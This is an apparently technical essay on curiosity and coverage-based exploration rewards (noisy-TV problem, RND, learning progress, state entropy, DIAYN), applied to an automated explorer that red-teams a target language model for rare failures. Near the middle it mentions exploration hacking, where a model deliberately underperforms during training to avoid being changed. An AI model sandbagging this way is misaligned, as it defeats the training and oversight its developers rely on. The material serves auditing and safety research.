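Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the curious agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still came to reach the reward consistently given enough time.

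If a television flickers by itself, the inverse model can ignore it, as it can the leaves. But if the agent changes the picture by pressing a button on a remote control, information about the picture helps the model guess the action, so training tends to make the encoder keep that information.

A similar problem arose without an added television in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Burda and colleagues tested RND on a version of the game that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. It scored 400 points on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus. The RND agent scored 8,152.

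### Ten coin tosses and a repeatable failure

Suppose the explorer can prompt the target to toss a coin ten times, and the target returns one of the 1,024 possible strings at random, which is harmless. In another conversation, the target always returns the same false answer. In both cases, the explorer's predictor starts by treating 1,024 replies as equally likely. The bonus is the predictor's surprise in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual reply.

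For the false answer, suppose the predictor weights its initial guess as one observation. After n identical replies, it assigns that reply a probability of (n + 1/1,024)/(n + 1). For the coin tosses, no predictor can average less than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of surprise, however long it trains.

| Visit | Bonus for the repeatable failure | Average bonus for the coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
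| 2 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Total for 100 visits | 16.6 | 1,000 |

An ideal planner could visit every other conversation once before settling on the coin tosses, since a first visit earns as much reward as the coin tosses do. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to follow this order, because only the coin tosses earn a high reward every time.

Rewarding failures as well, and giving the surprise bonus a small weight, does not fix this. Suppose a failure earns 1 point and each bit of surprise earns w points. If w is 0.2, the coin tosses, with 10 bits of surprise per visit, earn 2 points and a familiar failure earns about 1, so the explorer tosses coins. If w is 0.05, the coin tosses earn only 0.5, so the explorer repeats the familiar failure, just as it would without a bonus. An unfamiliar failure would earn 1.5, but to find one the explorer has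 to try many unfamiliar conversations, and most of these are harmless and earn only 0.5. No weight makes an unfamiliar harmless conversation earn more than the coin tosses, because both earn 10w.

Uncertainty is usually called epistemic when it is ignorance that more data would remove, and aleatoric when it is randomness that would remain. Mavor-Parker and colleagues split the expected squared error of a prediction into noise, bias and variance. A curious agent should look for variance, the part that more experience would reduce, but the agent observes only the total error.

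### Sources of noise in a language model

The most obvious source of noise is sampling. A target that picks its words partly at random gives a different reply each time someone asks for a poem, a password or a list of names. An auditor can make the target always choose its most probable word, but would then miss failures that occur only in some samples, such as the *WeirdChat* behaviours that appear in 1% of responses.

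Gibberish is another. A random string of characters has almost certainly never occurred before, so a method that rewards unfamiliar text can keep rewarding such strings even if the target answers each one with the same request for clarification.

The judge can also be a source of random noise. If the explorer's model predicts verdicts, a response that the judge calls a failure half the time gives a surprise reward of 1 bit every time the explorer produces it, while the reward for a clear case soon falls to zero. Borderline responses also receive the failure reward half the time, which gives the explorer a second incentive to return to them.

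The same problem can occur when the target isn't random. The *Large-Scale Study* notes that a predictor that is too simple or lacks information also causes it. For example, if the explorer keeps prompting the target for the product of two new ten-digit numbers, a target that can calculate gives the one correct answer each time, but a small predictor will never learn to produce it.

### Restricting the features

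Hou, An and Du compared several remedies in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), using a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative drop |
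|---|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Features from an inverse model, which should contain only what concerns the agent, did almost best without noise and worst with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had already found this weakness in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where they added an action that replaced the next frame with unrelated photographs. They also found a trap already present in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which a getaway car drives through mazes robbing banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-model features kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite that exploded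 at unpredictable moments.

This remedy seems especially weak for an explorer that talks to a language model. Nearly everything the target writes is a reaction to the explorer's message, so the remedy has little to filter out.

RND avoids noise differently, by giving its predictor a single right answer for each observation. That helps when randomness only decides which of two familiar rooms comes next, but not when the noise keeps producing new observations. The added photographs, for example, trapped the RND agents too. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports the same problem in a maze where the agent carries the television with it. The agent got its highest RND bonuses from watching the television. Only a version of RND with a memory of past surprises did better than an agent with no bonus, and the gain was moderate (0.9 against 0.85).

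### Subtracting the noise

The agents that Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed predict how wrong they are likely to be. One output of the network predicts the next state, and a second predicts the variance σ̂² of the error. Training divides the squared error by this variance and adds a penalty that grows with it. The network can therefore excuse a large error by predicting a large variance, but pays for doing so where the error was avoidable. The reward is what remains after the subtraction, averaged over the parts of the state:

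reward = average of [(s − ŝ)² − η σ̂²]

where η sets how much noise to subtract. In the coin-toss example, measured in bits, the estimate would approach 10 and the conversation would stop paying. In small grid worlds with an action that scrambled about half of the next observation, these agents explored almost as well as without noise, while agents with plain prediction error visited far fewer states.

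The method adds only a second output and two settings to tune, but the network isn't guaranteed to subtract only the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates can also be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where an explorer is supposed to spend its time. In the test with the car, noise reduced the method's coverage by 60%. Its result without noise was already the lowest in the table, so the settings may have been poorly suited to that task.

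Failures that occur only sometimes are a further difficulty. If the target fails in 1% of its replies to a prompt, that uncertainty is also irreducible, and a perfect estimate of it would remove the bonus. Losing the bonus is fine once the explorer has recorded the failure, but it is a problem if the network labels the prompt as noisy after a few varied replies, before the failure has appeared.

### Rewarding learning progress

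Schmidhuber's early idea of rewarding improvement avoids having to estimate noise. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou and colleagues propose one, which they call learning progress monitoring:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the algorithm records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. After every N steps, the dynamics model trains on everything collected so far.
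3. A separate error model learns, from a queue of recent records, how large the error was for each kind of observation and action before the latest update.
4. The reward is the error that this second model expects, minus the error the updated dynamics model actually makes.

The predictor's loss on the coin tosses is 10 bits both before and after an update, so the reward is zero. Its loss on the repeatable failure drops from 10 bits to 1, so the reward is 9. Hou and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with regular noise, that the reward is zero only when the dynamics model has learned nothing. If the reward compared single errors instead of expected ones, it would no longer track learning, since it could be negative even when the model had learned something.

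They first tested the method on pairs of digits, in which a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. The method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded one kind more than the other. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, their agents visited 1,434 on average when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when an idle action brought up a random photograph. Both were the best results for that kind of noise.

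Without noise, another method did slightly better than learning progress in the maze, and disagreement and inverse-model features both did clearly better with the car. In the noisy version, disagreement came close to learning progress, at 61.0% against 67.0%. That gap could easily be due to chance, since there were only five runs and learning progress had a spread of ±14.6 points.

A less obvious drawback is that the reward comes late. When the explorer first enters a conversation, neither version of the dynamics model has learned about it, so there is little improvement to reward. The explorer earns the 9 bits only if it returns after an update. An explorer that finds a rare failure once therefore gets little reward that would lead it to return.

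*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) instead limits the total reward an agent can get from curiosity. It defines a potential φ, a score for everything the agent has learned so far, and gives the agent a reward of γφ(now) − φ(one step earlier), where γ is a discount factor just below 1. For curiosity, part of φ could be the best accuracy the dynamics model has reached on a fixed set of examples. This best accuracy never falls and cannot exceed 100%, so the agent cannot keep earning reward forever by watching television. The paper proves that, late enough in training, the policy with the highest total reward is also nearly optimal for the task itself.

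That guarantee can work against the purpose of an audit. If the task reward is 1 for every failure, the optimal policy is to repeat a known failure, and the explorer will settle on that policy when the bonus runs out. To prevent this, the failure reward itself would have to fall with repetition. Somebody would also have to choose the fixed examples, preferably from regions that nobody has explored yet.

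### Surprise bonuses in language model training

CDE, short for curiosity-driven exploration, adds surprise to the training of language models on mathematics problems. A program checks each final answer, so the judge is consistent. For a response of T tokens, the bonus is the model's average surprise at its own words:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | the prompt and earlier tokens)

where π is the probability the model gave to token oₜ. The danger is plain from the formula, because a model can raise B just by writing more randomly. Dai and colleagues therefore cap it. If r is the reward for the answer, the model receives

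r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, for example, a correct answer worth 1 can rise to 1.25 at most, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise only to −0.75. Nonsense can't become profitable. Among correct answers, the cap still leaves room to favour unusual ones, and among wrong answers the confident ones receive the largest penalty.

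With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. The gain depended on lowering ω over time, since with a constant weight the average stayed at 48.2. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly.

If the explorer's reward r were 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the cap would be 0 for harmless conversations, so they would earn no bonus however new they were. Surprise would only help to rank successful attacks, and would not lead the explorer towards unfamiliar conversations. Scoring harmless conversations −1 would restore some of their bonus.

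Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on disagreement. They trained several value estimators on different samples of the data to predict the eventual reward from a partial response, and rewarded the spread of their predictions. This raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 estimators, and four did nearly as well. The spread shrank during training, much as a count bonus does. This bonus should be less vulnerable to noise than B, because estimators trained on enough random outcomes all converge on the same average.

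Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, apply the idea behind RND while a model is writing, without changing its weights. A small network learns to predict the model's last-layer activations from its first-layer ones. Where the prediction fails, the method treats the text as unexplored and makes the words that account for the error more probable. With β as the strength, each word's score becomes

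new score = original score + β × (original score − score implied by the prediction)

The small network learns from all the responses the model writes in parallel, so once one response has taken a certain route, the others are steered less towards it. On a set of difficult competition problems, the chance that at least one of 16 responses was correct rose only from 30.3% to 31.7%, although a measure of their variety rose from 0.32 to 0.46. Here too, the results depended on the strength, β. With 64 responses, the success rate was 40.0% at β = 0.1, 46.7% at 0.25 and 30.0% at 0.5. The method slowed generation by less than 5%.

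A small network that receives only first-layer activations may never eliminate all of its prediction error, because it lacks much of what determines the last layer. The remaining error would be noise caused by missing information.

### Recognising noise-seeking in a search log

The clearest sign that an explorer is drawn to noise is a bonus that does not fall with repeated visits. To check for this, an auditor can group the explorer's prompts by similarity and plot the bonus against the number of earlier visits to the same group. The curve declines when the bonus comes from something the explorer can learn, as with the repeatable failure, but stays flat when it comes from noise.

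To find the source of the noise, the auditor can send one of the suspicious prompts 20 times. If the replies vary as much as replies to different prompts do, the explorer is probably collecting sampling randomness. The auditor can also have the judge grade a single reply 20 times. If the grades change, the judge is a source of noise.

An agent attracted to random noise can still get a high coverage score. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze had an extra coordinate that changed at random. An RND agent covered 91% of the enlarged set of states, while an agent trying to reach a goal covered 36%. But many of the additional states differed only in the random number, and the RND agent's success rate fell by about 11%. A high task score doesn't rule out the problem either. In *Bank Heist*, the trapped agent's coverage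 of the maze dropped sharply, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared directly under its car.

When the explorer alternates between two nearly identical prompts, this is worth examining because it resembles the behavior of the agent that moved back and forth between two rooms. The explorer may have found the point at which the target refuses about half the time. For the bonus, this is noise, but an inconsistent refusal can also be a real failure.

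An agent may keep returning to the same states for reasons other than noise. Burda and colleagues noticed that RND agents, after collecting all the rewards they could reliably get, kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. An explorer that keeps returning to near-failures for this reason may be worth following, and repeating the prompt will show whether the replies are stable.

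The auditor can also add a source of random noise on purpose, for instance by including the coin-toss request among the explorer's possible opening messages. The share of queries that go to this request then directly measures noise-seeking, especially when compared with the share for an explorer with no bonus. In the four-room maze, the RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the agent with a goal.

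## Rewarding even coverage of states

Instead of rewarding an explorer for surprise, we can reward it for spreading its visits evenly over states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, define this goal through the state-visitation distribution, the share of its time that an agent spends in each state s:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. The discount factor γ, just below 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1.

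State entropy is the entropy of this distribution. With 1,000 states, its maximum is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, reached when every state gets the same share. Often no policy can reach that maximum, for example because every conversation passes through the same opening. The goal is then the highest entropy that any policy can reach.

### Random actions can cover very little

Policy entropy, which many reinforcement learning algorithms reward, measures how randomly an agent chooses its actions in each state rather than how evenly it visits the states. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor with 1,000 rooms and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to step left or right. Its policy entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. But most of its steps cancel out, so the farthest it gets from the start in 10,000 steps is only about 125 rooms on average. An agent that always steps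 right has a policy entropy of zero and visits every room in 999 steps.

In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe policy entropy as adding noise along one good path and state entropy as spreading visits over several. They trained agents on a simulated manipulation task, then put an obstacle on the best path. The agent trained with state entropy often got around it.

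In a language model, policy entropy measures how random the choice of the next word is. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.88, across four training runs, between policy entropy and the variety of five-word sequences in a mathematics model's responses. So an explorer with high policy entropy will probably vary its wording, but it may keep the same subject and strategy.

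### Building a mixture of policies

State entropy is awkward to maximise directly. The reward for visiting a state depends on how often the agent visits it already, and a policy halfway between two good ones can cover the states less evenly than either. Hazan and colleagues avoid the second problem by keeping a collection of policies. At the start of each run, the agent picks one at random and follows it to the end. The visits of the whole mixture are then just the weighted average of the visits of its members, which makes the optimisation well behaved. The algorithm repeats four steps:

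1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward that rises as its share of visits falls, essentially −log d(s). A state with half of the visits earns 1 bit, and one with 1/1,024 of them earns 10.
3. Train a new policy to collect as much of this reward as possible.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of the old ones by 1 − η.

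This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation technique. After enough rounds, the mixture's entropy is provably within any chosen distance ε of the best achievable, if the estimates in step 1 and the training in step 3 are accurate enough.

For objectives that change smoothly, the bound on the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Entropy does not change smoothly, because its slope becomes infinite as a state's share approaches zero. Hazan and colleagues therefore smooth it, which makes the bound grow with the number of states. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.1 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), their formula gives about 260 million rounds, each training a new policy. If the agent must also learn how the environment works, part of the bound on the number of runs grows with the cube of the number of states. These are worst-case figures,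 and real problems may need far fewer rounds.

An explorer that visits 905 of 1,000 states evenly and never enters the other 95 is still within 0.1 nats of the maximum entropy. If it missed only the ten kinds of conversation in which the invented target fails, its entropy would be 9.95 bits instead of the maximum of 9.97. An auditor therefore can't infer from high entropy that the explorer has visited every state.

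An alternative objective in the same paper fits an audit better. It averages log(1/d(s)) over all states equally, so it is infinite if any state is never visited. Hazan and colleagues minimised an equivalent quantity in experiments they call preliminary. Their agents controlled a pendulum with 64 states, a car in a valley with 90, and a four-legged robot whose 29 measurements the researchers reduced to seven. These agents covered the states more evenly than agents acting at random, and the robot reached more distinct positions in the same time as its mixture grew.

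The finished mixture no longer changes, so separate runs from it are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This helps an auditor because the Good–Turing estimate requires such draws.

The guarantee assumes that training in step 3 succeeds. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, links this theory to exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately performs badly during training so that training won't change it. If the explorer is a capable language model that does this, the guarantee no longer holds.

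### Nearest neighbours in large spaces

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) write in *SUN* that exact schemes like this one don't scale to deep reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Kulkarni (2026) presents a method that doesn't need repeated runs to estimate state visits, but tested it only in deterministic grid worlds.

In large spaces, researchers usually estimate entropy from the distances between points. Suppose we have n points and draw a sphere around one of them that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. The density there is roughly k/(nV), where V is the sphere's volume, so a larger sphere means lower density. Averaging −log density over all the points gives an estimate of the entropy without counting visits to each state.

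Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, turned this estimate into a reward. An encoder f converts each state into a short list of numbers, z = f(s). The algorithm then finds the k nearest neighbours of z among states from the agent's past, and pays

r = log(1 + average distance from z to its k nearest neighbours)

The 1 inside the logarithm makes the reward 0, rather than hugely negative, when a state coincides with its neighbours. If the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and the reward is log 1.2 = 0.18. If they lie at 2, 3 and 4, the reward is log 4 = 1.39, more than seven times as much. As the agent returns to that area, the states it visits there become neighbours of one another and the reward falls.

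The same estimate works for several policies at once. *K-Myriad* (2026) pools the states from a population of policies running in parallel and maximises the entropy of the pool, so a policy gains little by visiting states that another has visited.

Liu and Abbeel train the encoder on pairs of slightly shifted or recoloured copies of the same image, to give the two copies similar numbers and different images different ones. Choosing these alterations also means deciding which differences don't count as new. For an explorer of language models, the equivalent might be training on pairs of paraphrases.

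They also tested how much each part contributed on 26 Atari games, using a scale on which 0 is random play and 100 is human play. The median score was 47.5 for the full method, 33.2 with an untrained random encoder, and 20.8 with randomly chosen neighbours instead of the nearest ones. So distances in an untrained representation can still be useful, as *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) also proposed, but learning the representation helped.

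Entropy estimates based on distances in a learned representation are not guaranteed to measure the entropy of interest. *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling* (2026) generated data with only a few underlying dimensions and embedded them in 20 dimensions. The estimate approached the true entropy when computed from a representation that preserved the underlying dimensions, but the paper cautions that this may not hold for arbitrary learned representations.

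### Ten visits to each kind of conversation

The invented target has 1,000 kinds of conversation, so 10,000 queries spread evenly visit each kind ten times. The three mechanisms affect six, three and one of these kinds, so they produce 60, 30 and 10 failures, compared with 0.01 expected in total from ordinary use.

The result doesn't require perfectly even coverage. If the explorer picked a kind at random for each query, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never trying the one kind that reveals the third mechanism. With only 1,000 queries, that chance would be 37%.

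The more important assumption in this example is that the target fails every time. If it failed in only 1% of replies in that last kind of conversation, as with some of the *WeirdChat* behaviours, ten visits would have just under a 10% chance of revealing the third mechanism. Even coverage gives every state the same small number of tries, so it works poorly for failures that occur only sometimes. An auditor could keep the explorer's list of conversations and repeat each one more times.

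Even coverage of conversations also leaves mechanisms unevenly covered. The first mechanism gets six times as many failures as the third only because it appears in more kinds of conversation. To correct this, the representation would have to reflect the mechanisms, which the auditor doesn't know yet.

### When randomness adds states

Now suppose one of the harmless conversations is the request for ten coin tosses, and the representation records which of the 1,024 possible strings the model returned. The other 999 kinds of conversation and the 1,024 strings make 2,023 states. With perfectly even coverage, 50.6% of visits go to coin tosses, and the share of queries that fail drops from 1% to 0.49%. The three mechanisms now produce about 30, 15 and 5 failures.

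More training would not correct this, since it is the best possible solution to the objective. However, the noisy-TV problem is milder here than with prediction error, because each string becomes familiar after a few visits. The explorer still finds all three mechanisms.

But the damage grows quickly with the amount of randomness. Twenty coin tosses can produce 1,048,576 different strings. Covering states evenly then means spending 99.9% of visits on those strings, and 10,000 queries produce only about 0.1 failures on average. Ordinary replies from a language model have far more possible wordings than 20 coin tosses have outcomes.

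*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) has an even smaller example. An agent is in one of two possible worlds and gets one try. A test action always leads to the state that identifies the agent's world, while a random action leads to either of two states with equal probability. State entropy is highest when both states are equally likely, so an agent that maximises it always chooses the random action and never finds out which world it is in.

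*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared several exploration rewards in mazes whose layout changed every time. On one difficult maze, Liu and Abbeel's reward led to roughly twice as many successes as the researchers' own method. But when the researchers added a source of noise that the agent's actions triggered, the success rate with Liu and Abbeel's reward fell to near zero. The two methods that kept accumulating successes both used disagreement among several predictors.

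Recording only the explorer's prompt keeps the random strings out of the representation and brings the example back to 1,000 states. But a refusal and a dangerous answer to the same prompt then count as the same state, so the explorer isn't rewarded for the change an auditor most wants to see. A compromise is to record the kind of reply but not its exact words.

### Representations from language models

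Language models can supply a state representation that leaves out irrelevant detail. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that receive an embedding of a written description instead of the raw image. The model that writes the description can omit a flickering background, which might then no longer produce new states. It could also omit a small visual clue that matters.

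Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use a language model's own activations. For each response, they average the last-layer activations over all its tokens to get a vector h. They don't estimate entropy, but their bonus also rewards directions that earlier responses have left uncovered:

bonus(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over earlier responses

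I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose h has two components, λ is 1, and nine earlier responses had the vector (1, 0). A tenth response with that vector would earn 0.1, while one with (0, 1) would earn 1.

In the first experiments, a model wrote a large pool of answers to each problem, and the method chose a varied subset for a checker to grade. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient than choosing at random on four of five mathematics and programming tasks. The method reduces the number of checks but not the computing time, because the model still has to write the whole pool. It could suit an audit in which people judge the responses.

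The strongest models nearly always benefited from the method, but the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen sometimes did worse with it than with random selection. The method also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely words more probable. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses looked new in the representation but were not correct more often.

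They then added the bonus to reinforcement learning. On a set of competition problems, the resulting model had the same success rate with 80 attempts as a model with standard training had with 256. To calculate the bonus, the algorithm compares each response only with others to the same problem in the same batch, then discards them. This may be enough for mathematics, but in an audit, an explorer could produce the same eight varied attacks in every batch and keep its full bonus. The auditor would need to keep a record of earlier attacks throughout the search.

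*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes the same bonus as an option for training in areas where no program can check the answer, which is closer to an auditor's situation. So far, though, the clearest gains come from tasks with a reliable checker, and they are gains in the number of correct answers found, not in the number of kinds of failure.

### Spaces too large to cover

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-word prompts. No explorer can cover them all, and nearly all are gibberish. An explorer can cover a coarser representation that groups many prompts into each state, but then a prompt that triggers a failure through one exact phrase may share a state with thousands of harmless prompts, and a few visits to that state will probably miss it.

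One way to shrink the space is to keep the search close to plausible text. *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (2025) does something similar for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. It rewards samples that the original model rarely generates, penalizes drifting away from that model, and shows that the results stay within what the original could produce. That guarantee would be weaker for a language model, because it gives almost every string some tiny probability. Keeping the text plausible would depend mainly on the penalty, and a strong penalty would also discourage the odd prompts that trigger rare failures.

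Failures at the end of long conversations are even harder to find. Suppose a failure occurs only after ten particular moves in a row, and the explorer has four options for each move. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible conversations. If each counts as a separate state, 10,000 evenly spread conversations have about a 1% chance of including the right one, which is no better than choosing moves at random. Rewarding state entropy helps if the representation shows progress toward the failure, such as the target gradually becoming more compliant. The intermediate stages are then rare states with a high reward, so the explorer can learn to return to them and continue from there.

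The explorer also has to be able to return to the state it chooses. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts each run in one of two separate rooms. If it aims for the least visited place, it may choose one in the room it can't enter. Their *SUN* method multiplies a score for how easily the agent can reach a state by 1 divided by the number of visits. A state with a reachability of 0.5 and ten visits scores 0.05, one with a reachability of 0.01 and a single visit scores 0.01, and an unreachable one scores 0. The candidates come from the agent's past experience, so the method can return an explorer to rarely visited states but cannot aim for an unseen failure.

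### Adding a reward for failures

A reward for coverage alone does not depend on whether the states reached are harmful. Xiao and colleagues describe a related problem with simulated robots, for which pure exploration can produce extremely dynamic movements instead of useful behaviour. *SENSEI* (2025) tries to steer exploration towards meaningful situations with a reward distilled from a vision-language model's annotations. However, someone testing for failures already has a more direct signal from the judge.

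Ashlag and colleagues analyse objectives that combine the two, in which the agent maximises its average reward plus α times its state entropy. If the explorer can choose any kind of conversation freely, the best solution gives each kind a share of visits proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward there. With r = 1 for the ten failing kinds in the invented target and 0 for the others, 10,000 queries divide as follows:

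| α | Share of queries that fail | The same with 1,024 random strings | Visits to each harmless kind, without the strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 42% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.05 |

All ten failing kinds get equal shares at every value of α, so the explorer doesn't settle on a single failure as a success-only explorer does. The random strings also do less damage than when coverage alone is rewarded. This is an advantage over the surprise bonus, for which no weight made an unfamiliar harmless conversation worth more than the coin tosses.

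But the table describes an explorer that already knows which kinds fail. In practice, an explorer would treat a failing kind as harmless until it found a failure there. At α = 0.1, harmless kinds get 0.05 visits each, so an explorer that knows about six failing kinds would almost never find the other four. A sensible schedule would probably start with a large α and lower it later.

The judge's mistakes also get an equal share. If it wrongly flags 20 harmless kinds, two-thirds of the reported failures will be false. The explorer must also estimate its own state entropy from a limited number of runs. Ashlag and colleagues found that the benefits of state entropy shrank when there were few runs, and depended more on the number of runs than the benefits of policy entropy did.

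## Rewarding distinguishable skills, and why they can stay trivial

Rewards for surprise and for coverage produce one policy that keeps moving on to new behaviour. Skill discovery produces a set of behaviours, each selected by a code z. Such a set could be useful to an auditor, because entering the same code again repeats the behaviour, and a list of eight skills is easier to read than a log of 10,000 queries. But the standard objective does not depend on how much the behaviours differ, so skills that do almost nothing can maximise it.

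### From mutual information to a reward

We can write the mutual information between the state S and the code Z in two ways:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

According to the second line, mutual information is high when the visited states vary overall but each code leads to predictable states. The two lines are always equal, but they require different estimates and so lead to different algorithms.

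*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) used the first form in a method called DIAYN. DIAYN picks each of N codes with equal probability, which fixes H(Z) at log N. An earlier method also learned how often to use each code. In the paper's comparison, that method soon sampled only a handful of codes, because the ones that already worked well got most of the training.

The other term, −H(Z|S), is the average of log p(z|s), where p(z|s) is the probability that code z was in use, given state s. Nobody knows this probability exactly, so a classifier called the discriminator learns an estimate, q(z|s). Replacing p with q can only lower the average:

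I(S;Z) ≥ average of [log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative. A policy that raises the right-hand side therefore raises a guaranteed minimum of the mutual information. DIAYN pays the policy the part in brackets:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely codes, a state that identifies the code with certainty earns 2 bits. A state that reveals nothing about the code has q = 1/4 and earns 0, and one that points to a different code earns a negative reward. The policy doesn't affect the term log p(z), but without it every reward would be zero or less, and an explorer that could end a conversation would learn to do so immediately.

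DIAYN also gives a small reward for random actions. A skill that acts randomly must keep some distance from the states other skills visit to remain recognisable, or it would stray into them.

The discriminator receives states but not actions, since an observer cannot tell how hard a robot grips a cup that doesn't move. For an explorer of language models, the equivalent is to give the discriminator only the target's replies. If it also received the explorer's messages, the explorer could use a different phrase for each code and collect the full reward without changing what the target does.

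### One training round

A round with four codes could go like this:

1. The algorithm draws a code, say 3, and keeps it for the whole conversation.
2. The policy receives the code together with the conversation so far, and writes the next message.
3. The discriminator reads the target's reply and estimates the probability of each code. If code 3 has by chance led to chess a little more often than the others, a reply about chess might get q = 0.4, which earns 0.68 bits.
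4. Reinforcement learning makes the messages that led to chess more probable under code 3. Under code 1 the same reply might get q = 0.2 and earn −0.32 bits, so code 1 moves away from chess.
5. The discriminator trains on the new replies and their codes, and its estimate for chess rises.

Accidental differences grow in this way until each code produces its own distinct behaviour. The policy and the discriminator both do better when the codes are easy to recognise, so their objectives are aligned. This avoids much of the instability of methods that train two networks against each other.

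In simulation, a two-legged "cheetah" trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. On several benchmark tasks, one of the skills solved the task although the algorithm never received the task's reward.

Part of this success may be due to the simulator. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, point out that it ended an episode when the robot lost its balance, so any agent with a positive reward could collect more of it by staying upright. In their test on a one-legged hopper, when a fall ended the episode, DIAYN did better than an agent with prediction-error curiosity, but an agent given a constant reward of 1 per step did best. When every episode lasted 1,000 steps, DIAYN and the constant-reward agent scored close to zero on the task, but the curious agent did not.

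### Four skills in four adjacent cells

Laskin and colleagues illustrate the objective's weakness with a 10 × 10 grid and four skills. Suppose each skill takes the agent to a different cell next to the starting point. The cell then always identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the maximum for four skills. The agent has visited only four of the 100 cells, but visiting more would not increase the objective.

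Skills that divide the whole grid into four blocks of 25 cells also score 2 bits. By the second formula, their state entropy is 6.64 bits, but 4.64 bits remain once we know the skill. The four static skills have a state entropy of 2 bits, and none remains once we know the skill. Covering more cells in this way raises both terms by the same amount, so the difference stays at 2 bits.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an even division of such a grid is one optimum of their objective when actions earn no entropy reward, and close to optimal when they do, though they describe it as the unique optimum. The entropy reward favours the larger blocks, because a skill cannot move at random and also stay in one cell. But with four possible moves and the weight of 0.1 that they used, it adds at most 0.2 bits per step. It may not help a language explorer at all, since the explorer can keep varying its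 wording and still talk about chess.

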